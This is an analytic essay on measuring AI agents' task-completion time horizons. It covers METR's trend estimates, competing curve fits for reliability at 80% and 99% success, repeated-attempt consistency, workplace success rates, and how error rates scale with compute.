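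### The record so far

Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025). Using 170 tasks, they found that the leading models' 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizon was shorter but doubled at almost exactly the same pace. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the statistical model doesn't use release dates, so the method doesn't build in the steady growth.

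In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or longer, up from 14. The estimated doubling time over the whole period stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept its old estimates for models before 2023. For models since 2023, the estimate fell from 165 days to 131 (95% interval 107 to 161). For models since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89.

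| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the others come from the January release. In March, METR corrected a fitting mistake that had raised recent models' horizons by up to a quarter, which is probably why Lewis gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes instead of 320. The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Changing the tasks and the software that runs them raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered one GPT-4 version's by 57%.

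The intervals widen for the longest horizons because METR can estimate a horizon only if the agent fails enough of the longer tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the longest tasks METR had. Joel Becker of METR told Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that adding or removing one task could have changed the model's estimate from about 14 hours (the value before the correction) to 8 or 20 hours.

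Failures on easy tasks also distort the estimate. METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the hypothetical model was strictly better, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted line shallower, so it drops to 80% at a shorter task length and to 50% at a longer one.

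By May 2026 the best estimate, for Claude Mythos Preview, was about 16 hours, though METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some with no clear right answer.

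Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time on METR's earlier chart as four months, close to METR's figure of 131 days for models since 2023. It also reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that requires judgement. They designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff found useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

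A time horizon describes only one kind of task. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but that horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. Results from real workplaces are also lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks in October.

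### Three curves through the same points

METR reports horizons at 50% and 80% success rates because it can measure those best, but many employers need 99% reliability. Estimating the 99% horizon means extending a curve beyond the range where the data constrain it, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of curve. METR uses a *log-logistic* curve, which is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length.

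Ord argued in 2025 that a model with a constant hazard rate, which has one adjustable parameter, fits METR's data about as well as a model with two. It fit some of the six agents Ord plotted better and others worse. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 25% of the 50% horizon, while a constant rate implies 32%. Ord considered the two figures close enough given the noise.

Hamilton (2026) then fitted a *Weibull curve*, a standard tool for studying how long patients or machine parts last. Its formula is

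P(success) = e^(−(λt)^κ),

where λ sets the overall failure rate and the shape parameter κ determines whether the hazard rate changes with length. At κ = 1 the rate is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. Below 1 the rate falls. At κ = 0.6, for example, the hazard rate ten hours into a task is 40% of the rate one hour in.

Every model Hamilton tested had a κ below 1. The leading models fell between 0.6 and 0.9, and people doing the same tasks had a κ of 0.37. Better models had a much lower λ, but κ had no clear relationship with model size. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, Ord accepted that the hazard rate probably isn't constant. Ord was persuaded because κ was significantly below 1 for every model, with most values near 0.6. The better fit alone would not have been enough, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at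 least as well.

Choosing between the Weibull and METR's log-logistic curve is harder. Each fitted seven of the fourteen language models better, and an overall score that penalises complexity slightly favoured the log-logistic. In METR's tests on unseen groups of tasks, the Weibull did about as well as a log-logistic with a separate slope for each model, and a log-logistic with one shared slope beat both.

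Take an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours. On the Weibull curve, its horizon at success rate s is

10 hours × (ln(1/s) / ln(2))^(1/κ).

For 99% success, the part in brackets is 0.0145. With κ = 1, the 99% horizon is 0.0145 × 600 minutes, or about 9 minutes. With κ = 0.6, 0.0145 is raised to the power 1.67, giving 0.00086 and a horizon of 31 seconds. The table also includes a log-logistic curve with the same 50% and 80% horizons as the second row.

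| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 100-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 3.2 hours | 8.7 minutes | 0.1% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds | 6% |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.73 | 1.5 hours | 69 seconds | 16% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.37 | 28 minutes | 0.4 seconds | 20% |

An agent with a falling hazard rate succeeds less often on short tasks, and more often on very long ones, than it would with a constant rate and the same 50% horizon. Its horizon also shrinks faster as the required success rate rises. Each additional nine of reliability (99.9% success instead of 99%, for example) makes the horizon ten times shorter with a constant rate and 46 times shorter with κ = 0.6.

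Ord reports that Hamilton's Weibull fits put the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's curve gives, and concludes that nobody knows the true figure. In the table the difference is only about twofold, because both curves have the same 80% horizon. Curves fitted separately to noisy results can disagree at 80% and differ even more at 99%. A good measurement of the 80% or 90% horizon would therefore remove much of the disagreement, even without data at 99%.

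Ord finds the Weibull curve slightly more plausible in advance. But taken literally, the bottom row of the table means that people with a ten-hour horizon could reach 99% success only on tasks that take less than half a second. People can read a short sentence or add two small numbers with better than 99% reliability, so the Weibull curve fitted to people must be wrong at this extreme. It may be wrong there for agents as well.

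The choice of curve also affects forecasts. Suppose the 50% horizon is ten hours now. If the shape of the curve stays the same, the 99% horizon will reach ten hours after about six doublings with a constant rate, or about ten with κ = 0.6. At one doubling every four months, that takes two years with a constant rate and nearly three and a half with κ = 0.6.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected to the excitement about Mythos Preview, arguing that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that METR has no data at 95% or 99%. The objection is fair as far as current usefulness goes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam gives the model's 80% horizon as four hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon. A log-logistic curve fitted to those two horizons puts the 99% horizon at about ten minutes, and a Weibull curve puts it at about five.

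The objection applies less to the trend. If models improve by lowering λ while κ stays the same, as Hamilton found, the horizons at 50%, 80% and 99% double at the same rate. METR expects this too, but estimates that checking it directly would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no model could reach 99% success, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

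### What a falling hazard rate means

Hamilton found the low values of κ reassuring about long tasks because they suggest that agents overcome problems as they work and become less likely to fail as they continue. But METR's data record only whether each attempt succeeded, not when it went wrong. The curve compares success on short tasks with success on other, longer tasks, so it doesn't show what happens during a single attempt. Hamilton also warns that length and difficulty are almost impossible to separate in these data.

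A mix of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant hazard rate, also produces a falling rate overall, as Ord noted in a footnote in 2025. Such a mix can exactly reproduce METR's curve with β = 1. Suppose the tasks' hazard rates follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1/h. Average success on tasks of length t is then h/(h + t), so the odds of success are h/t. Some mixture of constant rates will also reproduce any Weibull curve with κ below 1. Data on average success at each length therefore cannot show that agents get steadier as they work, however much is collected.

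Tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for an agent, and METR has direct evidence of this from GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes METR's estimate of the model's horizon at the time, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of solving each task, six attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time. The curve's shape near the horizon therefore depends more on which tasks the agent can do than on luck during the work.

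Errors in the human times also make κ look smaller. If METR has overestimated some task lengths and underestimated others, success will appear to fall more gradually than it does. METR finds that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. By a rough calculation, errors of that size would make a constant hazard rate look like a κ of about 0.8. That could explain the κ values near the top of Hamilton's range but not those at 0.6.

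The effect of better accuracy on the horizon depends on why the hazard rate falls. If the rate falls during each task, with κ = 0.6, cutting it tenfold at every moment would make the horizon 46 times longer, and cutting it by only 34% would double the horizon. If the falling rate comes from a mix of tasks instead, a tenfold cut would make the horizon ten times longer, as usual. The evidence from GPT-5 favours the mix as at least a large part of the explanation.

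Tasks as METR defines them may not fit the model of a simple chain of steps. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them separately. It wants tasks like debugging a complex system, in which each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones. The later parts of such a task may be harder than the earlier parts, or easier once the worker understands the system.

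### People on the same tasks

In the data from Kwa and colleagues, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard rate would predict 25% success at three hours and about 0.4% at twelve, but people still succeeded more than 20% of the time at twelve hours. Hamilton's κ of 0.37 describes the same slow decline. Hamilton estimates that GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 have about the same λ as people, so the remaining difference is in κ.

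Hamilton and Ord both suggest that people may be better than agents at correcting their mistakes. Two more ordinary explanations are at least as likely. The human curve pools people of different ability, and the weaker ones drop out first, just as hard tasks do. Each agent has its own curve, which avoids this mixing. METR also says people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. Such failures lower success on short tasks as well as long ones, which flattens the curve and lowers κ.

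*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses the human curve to define a different horizon, the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than people. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. But it is extremely sensitive to the slopes of the two curves. Suppose people have a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours and a slope β of 0.5, and a model has a 50% horizon of five hours. The curves cross at about 100 hours if the model's slope is 0.7, about 2,000 hours if it is 0.6, and about 850,000 hours if it is 0.55. If the slopes are equal, the curves never cross, and the model is more reliable at every task length.

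Small errors in the slope can therefore produce enormous horizons, such as the one in the title of a LessWrong post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*. One commenter on the post argued that the models' slope basically caught up with the human one with Claude 4.5. But in Hamilton's fits, the κ of Opus 4.5 is close to that of other models. Ord found this puzzling because the model had an excellent 50% horizon but only an ordinary 80% horizon, as a lower, more human κ would produce.

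The apparent change in slope may be noise. In METR's analysis, a few failures on very easy tasks are enough to flatten a model's curve, and giving all models the same slope predicts unseen results better than estimating a slope for each. Until METR has many more tasks, there is little evidence for claims that one model's reliability is more human-like than another's.

### How good are the human times?

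Every horizon depends on the times METR assigns to its tasks, and those for long tasks are the least certain. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1, only five have measured human times. METR treats all 31 times as exact when it fits its curves.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) is a reanalysis that carries the uncertainty in the human times through to the results. This widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. If all the human times were off in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be 2.3 times too long or too short. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

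An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, because it multiplies every horizon by that factor too. Only an error whose factor varies with task length can affect the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suggests one that can't be checked with the published data: METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people. The recorded times for those tasks would then be shorter than the people who did the easier tasks would have needed, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows. If true length rose as the 1.1 power of recorded length, for example, a measured doubling time of 131 days would really be 119.

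Some other corrections raise the horizons, and others lower them. METR leaves out failed human attempts, although a person working for six hours without success is some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. Counting such attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. Random errors in the human times inflate the horizons of the best models, because the tasks that look longest tend to be those whose lengths METR has overestimated. METR's attempt to remove this effect lowers the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain. People who already know a codebase would also finish faster than METR's contractors, who start each task with little context.

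These errors matter much more to someone deciding what to delegate than to someone forecasting progress. Whether an agent's horizon is 7 hours or 16 makes a great difference to a firm with a two-day job. At the pace since 2023, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in about five months, so an error of that size would shift the forecast date for week-long tasks by only about five months.

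## Repeated attempts and agents at work

An agent that solves half of a set of tasks may have an even chance on each one, or it may always solve the same half and fail the rest. If testers run each task only once, both kinds of agent score about 50%. Running each task several times distinguishes them and shows whether a failed task is worth retrying.

### Eight passes in a row

Testers measure repeated attempts at a task in two ways. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *passᵏ* is the chance that all k succeed. τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark from 2024, introduced *passᵏ*. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) quotes τ-bench's best-known result, that OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt but succeeded on all eight attempts at only 25%.

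The drop to 25% is much smaller than it would be if every task had the same 61% chance of success. In that case, the agent would pass eight times in a row on only about 2% of tasks (0.61⁸). The chance must therefore differ from task to task, with failures clustered in some tasks and successes in others.

The two published figures don't show how the chances differ. The table gives two invented mixtures that match both.

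| Chance of passing each task | One attempt | All eight succeed | At least one of eight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% on every task | 61% | 2% | nearly 100% |
| 100% on a quarter of tasks, 48% on the rest | 61% | 25% | 99.6% |
| 100% on 22%, 70% on 56%, zero on 22% | 61% | 25% | 78% |

When a test suite can recognise a correct result, retrying solves nearly all the tasks in the second row, but it never solves the last 22% in the third. Without a way to check results, the user doesn't know which of the eight attempts to keep.

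Clustering is compatible with a constant error rate within each task, since some tasks may have more steps or harder ones. With a constant rate, passing an n-step task eight times in a row is as hard as completing one chain of 8n similar steps, so repeated runs can substitute for longer tasks. A Weibull curve with 61% success at one length and 25% at eight times that length has a shape parameter κ of 0.5, close to the values near 0.6 that Hamilton found in METR's data. Here the low value must come from differences between tasks, because each run starts afresh and agents can't become more reliable from one run to the next.

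### When a second try helps

Failures cluster more strongly in some models than in others. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested twelve models three times on 226 questions about changes in land use visible in satellite images. The table compares the results for two of them with what would happen if each model had the same chance of success on every question.

| Model | Right all three times | Right once or twice | Never right |
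|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, actual | 193 | 13 | 20 |
| Same 89% chance on every question | 158 | 67 | under 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna, actual | 42 | 100 | 84 |
| Same 40% chance on every question | 15 | 163 | 48 |

In these counts, a second try corrects a smaller share of the stronger model's failures. Opus 5.5 is right 89% of the time on a first attempt, but after a wrong answer its next attempt is right only about 17% of the time. For the much weaker GPT-6 Luna, the figures are 40% and 25%.

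Consistency also varied by question type. The six leading models had mixed results on 13.7% of mapping questions, but on only 4.6% of questions they could answer by calculating from recorded data. Repeated runs don't show why Opus 5.5 never got 20 of the questions right. Those questions may be beyond the model's ability, or their official answers may be wrong.

### Repeated runs at different task lengths

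Khanal and colleagues ran ten open-weight models three times on each of 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks into four groups by how long each would take a person.

| Human time | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 30B | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 92.9% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 92.9% | 44.4% | 47.5% | 59.8% |
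| 30 to 120 minutes | 84.8% | 37.4% | 22.2% | 50.5% |
| 120 minutes or more | 79.8% | 54.5% | 34.3% | 52.1% |

Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B were about equally good at the shortest tasks but 20 points apart on the longest, a difference that a test on short tasks would not have shown.

Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than pⁿ, but this depends on treating the 30-to-120-minute tasks as four times as long as the shortest ones. On that assumption, pⁿ predicts 33% success for Qwen3 30B, which actually achieved 22%. In minutes, these tasks are at least six times as long, which lowers the prediction to 19% or less. The longest tasks are at least 24 times as long as the shortest, so a constant hazard rate would give DeepSeek V3 at most 17% on them and Qwen3 30B about 0.1%. Their actual success rates were 80% and 34%, so success fell much more slowly than pⁿ when task length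 is measured by the time humans take.

However, the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how many steps an agent needs. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. Between the shortest and longest groups of tasks, average scores, which gave partial credit, fell from 0.74 to 0.71 for documents and from 0.90 to 0.44 for software.

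Some of the difficulty of long tasks is there from the start. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before it finished the first part of the task rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest, and DeepSeek V3's share rose from 2% to 11%. The simpler explanation for this is that the first part of a long task is itself harder. Khanal and colleagues attribute the rise to mistakes that lead to more mistakes, but there had been little time for mistakes to build up.

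They also report that success rates varied more between longer tasks than between shorter ones for the best models, and less for the weakest, and they call high variation a sign of capability. Most of this follows from the average success rates, so the variation adds little information. The variance of pass-or-fail results is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, and it is largest when p is 50%. DeepSeek V3 fell from 93.3% on the two shorter groups to 83.2% on the two longer ones. That drop alone would multiply the variance by 2.2, and the measured increase was a factor of 2.5. For Qwen3 32B, the predicted and measured factors are both 1.26.

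Their advice to split long tasks into short ones also requires checking each part and repeating any failures before the next part begins. They calculate that restarting DeepSeek V3 for each short part would raise its success on the longest tasks from 80% to 93%, its rate on short tasks. But all the parts have to succeed. A two-hour task has 24 five-minute parts, so at 92.9% per part, the whole task would succeed only 17% of the time (0.929²⁴). Giving agents a scratchpad for notes lowered the partial-credit scores of six models on longer tasks and left the other four roughly unchanged.

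### Whether reliability lags behind accuracy

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* covers 15 agents on τ-bench and GAIA. It reports that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases while reliability improved only slightly. The tracker's definition of reliability accounts for part of this difference.

For each task, the tracker takes the share of runs that succeeded, p̂, and scores the consistency of the outcome as

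(2p̂ − 1)².

An agent's outcome consistency is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and zero if it succeeds half the time. An agent that improves from no successes to some on a hard task therefore becomes less consistent. On the leaderboard, agents with 16.7% and 79.1% accuracy have outcome consistencies of 0.80 and 0.81, while one with 50.3% accuracy has only 0.55.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability (how well an agent's confidence matches its results) and robustness to faults and reworded requests. The least accurate agent already scores 0.92 for robustness, so that third of the average can hardly rise. A fairer test of the claim would compare passᵏ over time. Princeton does find a substantial gap between pass@k and passᵏ for every model. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

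Agents coped well with faulty tools, but many did worse when the tester rephrased the instructions. Tests that repeat a task word for word may therefore overstate how consistent an agent will be for users, who rarely phrase a request the same way twice.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark from November, tests whether models are consistent across repeated tries and across variants of a question. It has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they were consistently right across repeated tries and variants for only 85.8% of families on average. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First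 Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

A family probably counts toward the 85.8% only if all sixteen answers are right, four tries at each of four variants. If only four answers had to be right, a 3% error rate could spoil at most 12% of families, but about 14% failed. If sixteen independent answers each had a 97% chance of being right, only 61% of families would be free of errors. The actual share is 85.8%, so mistakes cluster here as well, and the models are more consistent than their accuracy alone would suggest.

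The leading models succeeded at least once in every family, so they did not completely lack the ability to answer these questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. The failure rates don't apply to easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one of five earlier models got wrong in four tries.

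### What OpenAI's researchers see

AI companies can also observe how often agents succeed at work that employees give them. For its September 2026 report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify its researchers' coding sessions by outcome and by how long the task would have taken a person. OpenAI left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. In its November update, it estimated how often agents completed tasks on their own.

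| Human time | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If the hazard rate were constant, agents would have succeeded on about 5% of the longer tasks in March and 21% in October, but they did considerably better. As on benchmarks, success falls more slowly with task length than a constant hazard rate would imply.

The kind of work seems to matter more than its length. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories from August to October, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Some of these differences may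 reflect length, since monitoring tasks may be shorter than programming tasks.

### Naam's case against the benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues from such data that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do at work, and that the gap is widening. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long.

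Naam extrapolates the benchmark side of this comparison from a general capability score compiled by the research group Epoch AI, using a rule of thumb that every five points double METR's 80% horizon. METR's own four-hour figure for Claude Mythos Preview is 15 times OpenAI's, not 33 times.

Part of the gap may also come from timing different people. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, METR's four hours could correspond to as little as 24 minutes of their time. Even if Naam's larger ratios are divided by ten, a gap of three or four times remains. There is good evidence that horizons are shorter at work, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

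Naam has less support for the claim that they grow much more slowly. Google published figures for only one period, which is not enough to show a trend. According to Naam, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied, but a trend at 80% depends heavily on the slope of the fitted curve. The next table applies METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's success rates in March and October, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two groups of tasks.

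| Curve | 50% horizon, March to October | 80% horizon, March to October |
|---|---|---|
| Separate slope for each month | 51 minutes to 2.2 hours | 13 to 16 minutes |
| Same slope in both months | 37 minutes to 2.5 hours | 7 to 28 minutes |

The 50% horizon grows 2.6-fold or fourfold in seven months, doubling every three and a half to five months. METR's benchmark trend, which doubles in a little over four months, is within that range. The 80% horizon may have grown by less than a third or quadrupled. Two groups of tasks aren't enough to tell which, especially since the tasks in both take far longer than 28 minutes, but they do show that the 80% horizon can grow slowly while the 50% horizon grows rapidly.

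Less evidence is available for Anthropic. Naam complains that the company has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's, and that it made METR redact the strongest evidence from a report on Anthropic's internal progress. That report estimates that Anthropic's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, but the index doesn't measure success rates by task length.

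### Why figures from work and from benchmarks differ

A benchmark keeps its tasks fixed, whereas people at work change what they delegate as agents improve. Suppose an agent solves 90% of easy two-hour tasks and 20% of hard ones. If its users give it four easy tasks for every hard one, it succeeds 76% of the time. A better agent still solves 90% of the easy tasks but now solves 40% of the hard ones, so users start to delegate equal numbers of each, and the success rate falls to 65%. Success rates can also overstate improvement, if users learn which jobs an agent does well and stop giving it the rest. OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise since March, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

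Some requests at work are also ambiguous or impossible, and these shorten the horizon most at high success rates. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. If 10% of requests are impossible, it has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which cuts its 80% horizon to 30 minutes. If 15% are impossible, the 80% horizon falls to 15 minutes, while the 50% horizon is still 2.8 hours. At 20%, no task is short enough for the agent to reach 80%. Naam's 16 minutes already includes an allowance for such requests and for faulty tools, but the example shows how sensitive the estimate is to the size of that allowance.

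People also step in while an agent is working. In the six months that OpenAI's September report covers, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. In the two-state chain, this help raises the repair rate, so success with it is weak evidence of how far the agent would get alone. Counting every intervention as a failure can underestimate the agent, because it might have recovered by itself, or the person may only have changed the request.

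Finally, a program marks each answer on a benchmark, but at work a person has to judge whether the job is done. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents sometimes produce work that looks finished but contains mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. Leaving out unclear cases can bias the measured success rate in either direction. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 50 clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain. Leaving out the uncertain tasks gives a success rate of 71%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 80%.

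## What it costs to cut the error rate

To finish longer jobs without help, agents need to make fewer fatal errors, which takes more computing power, data or engineering. A horizon ten times longer requires a tenfold cut in the error rate, so whether it is worth pursuing depends on the resources that cut takes. Estimates of how errors fall with training compute imply that a tenfold cut, such as going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step, takes between about 160 times and about 3 million times as much compute.

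### Accuracy that rises in equal steps

On many tests, each tenfold increase in compute or data adds roughly the same number of percentage points to a language model's score. A LessWrong user disputed the common conclusion that further scaling will soon cost more than it is worth, arguing that these tests require only a step or two, while much of the economic value of AI lies in long tasks. Raising per-step accuracy from 98% to 99%, for example, raises success on a hundred-step task from 13% to 37%.

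The argument assumes that steps are independent, that any error is fatal, and that accuracy per step is a constant multiple of accuracy on the short test. A commenter pointed out that, for a fixed number of steps n, pⁿ is a polynomial in p, not an exponential. The longest task that a model can complete at a fixed success rate does grow faster than linearly with p. The author agreed and changed the conclusion, which had also described METR's time horizons as growing linearly when they were growing exponentially.

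A bigger problem is that accuracy can't keep rising by equal amounts. Suppose a model starts at 90% per-step accuracy and gains three points with each tenfold increase in compute. Its 50% horizon goes from 6.6 steps to 9.6, then 17, then 69, so the third increase quadruples the horizon. But a fourth would take accuracy to 102%. The gains therefore have to shrink just as the horizon starts to grow quickly, and the compute needed for a long horizon depends on how they shrink.

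### Errors that fall as a power of compute

The simplest realistic assumption is that the error rate falls as a power of compute, C:

ε = k × C^(−α), and therefore H ≈ (0.693/k) × C^α.

Here k is a constant and α determines how quickly the error rate falls as compute increases. Multiplying compute by 10^(1/α) cuts the error rate tenfold, whatever the starting rate.

| α | Horizon with ten times the compute | Compute needed to double the horizon | Compute needed for one more nine |
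|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times as long | 2 times as much | 10 times as much |
| 0.454 | 2.8 times | 4.6 times | 160 times |
| 0.3 | 2.0 times | 10 times | 2,150 times |
| 0.154 | 1.4 times | 90 times | 3.1 million times |

Each additional nine of accuracy multiplies the cost by the same factor. At α = 0.3 and constant prices, if $1 million of compute buys 99% accuracy, 99.9% costs about $2 billion and 99.99% about $5 trillion. If α is below 1, the planning horizon grows more slowly than spending.

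The lowest exponent in the table comes from a calculation by Fogelson and colleagues. They treat the chance of a correct token as e^(−loss), where *loss* measures how badly a model predicts text, leaving out the part that no model could remove. Halving the error rate then means halving this loss, which takes roughly 90 times as much training compute under the Chinchilla scaling law, a widely used formula for how loss falls with model size and data. But loss is an average over all the tokens in ordinary text, most of which have little to do with any particular task, so errors on a task may fall faster or slower.

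*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives the exponent of 0.454 from time horizons themselves, by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share training methods, so they differ mainly in compute. Time horizon rose roughly as a power of compute over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. Most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and two families of fairly weak models are limited evidence for a general law.

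### What benchmark scores show

A more direct test of the power law uses accuracy. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters at Apple and tested them on twelve benchmarks, from science questions to programming. After an allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, a two-parameter formula described accuracy Q well:

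−ln(Q) = A / C^α.

This formula suits chains of steps, because −ln(Q) for a question of m steps is m times −ln(p) for one step. The unknown m therefore changes A but not α. Since the horizon is inversely proportional to −ln(p), it grows exactly as C^α.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to their smaller training runs and predicted scores for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions missed by two percentage points on average. That is good for a model that scores 60%, but far too coarse for long chains, because accuracies of 98% and 99.9% differ by less than two points yet give horizons of 34 and 693 steps. Krajewski and colleagues also don't explain why the power law holds, and it may partly reflect the mix of easy and hard questions in each benchmark.

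According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI predicted a related measure before it released GPT-4, the model's average *log* pass rate on programming problems, using models with up to a thousand times less compute. This average suits chains better than average accuracy does, because the logs of the pass rates add up to the log of the chance of solving every problem in a row. Individual problems did not always follow the smooth trend.

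*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead fits an S-shaped logistic curve, using a method similar to item response theory, in which the logit of a model's score rises linearly with its capability. Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that capability, measured this way, rises roughly with the logarithm of compute. The odds of a right answer would then grow as a power of compute. When errors are rare, the horizon would grow in the same way as under Apple's formula, so the two curves differ mainly at low scores. However, the logistic curve was chosen for simplicity, and its good fit in the middle of the range doesn't show how much compute another nine takes near 100%.

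Many tasks follow neither curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found a close fit to a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. Apple's results don't contradict this, because they come from a single training recipe and the extrapolations used only scores at least five points above guessing. A developer with a stable recipe may be able to predict how much compute the next improvement on a familiar test will take, but the compute needed to add a nine of accuracy varies across tasks and recipes.

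### Gains that look sudden

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) uses the formula pⁿ to explain why large models seemed to acquire abilities abruptly. It assumes that loss per token falls smoothly as models grow, while a test gives credit only if every token of an answer is right. A model that gets each digit right 50%, 80% or 95% of the time will get a five-digit answer right 3%, 33% or 77% of the time.

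"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Ability appeared to arrive suddenly when only exact answers counted, but it improved smoothly when the same answers were scored by the number of wrong tokens. A larger set of test questions also showed that small models that had seemed to score zero got a few answers right. In the BIG-Bench collection of benchmarks, more than 92% of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

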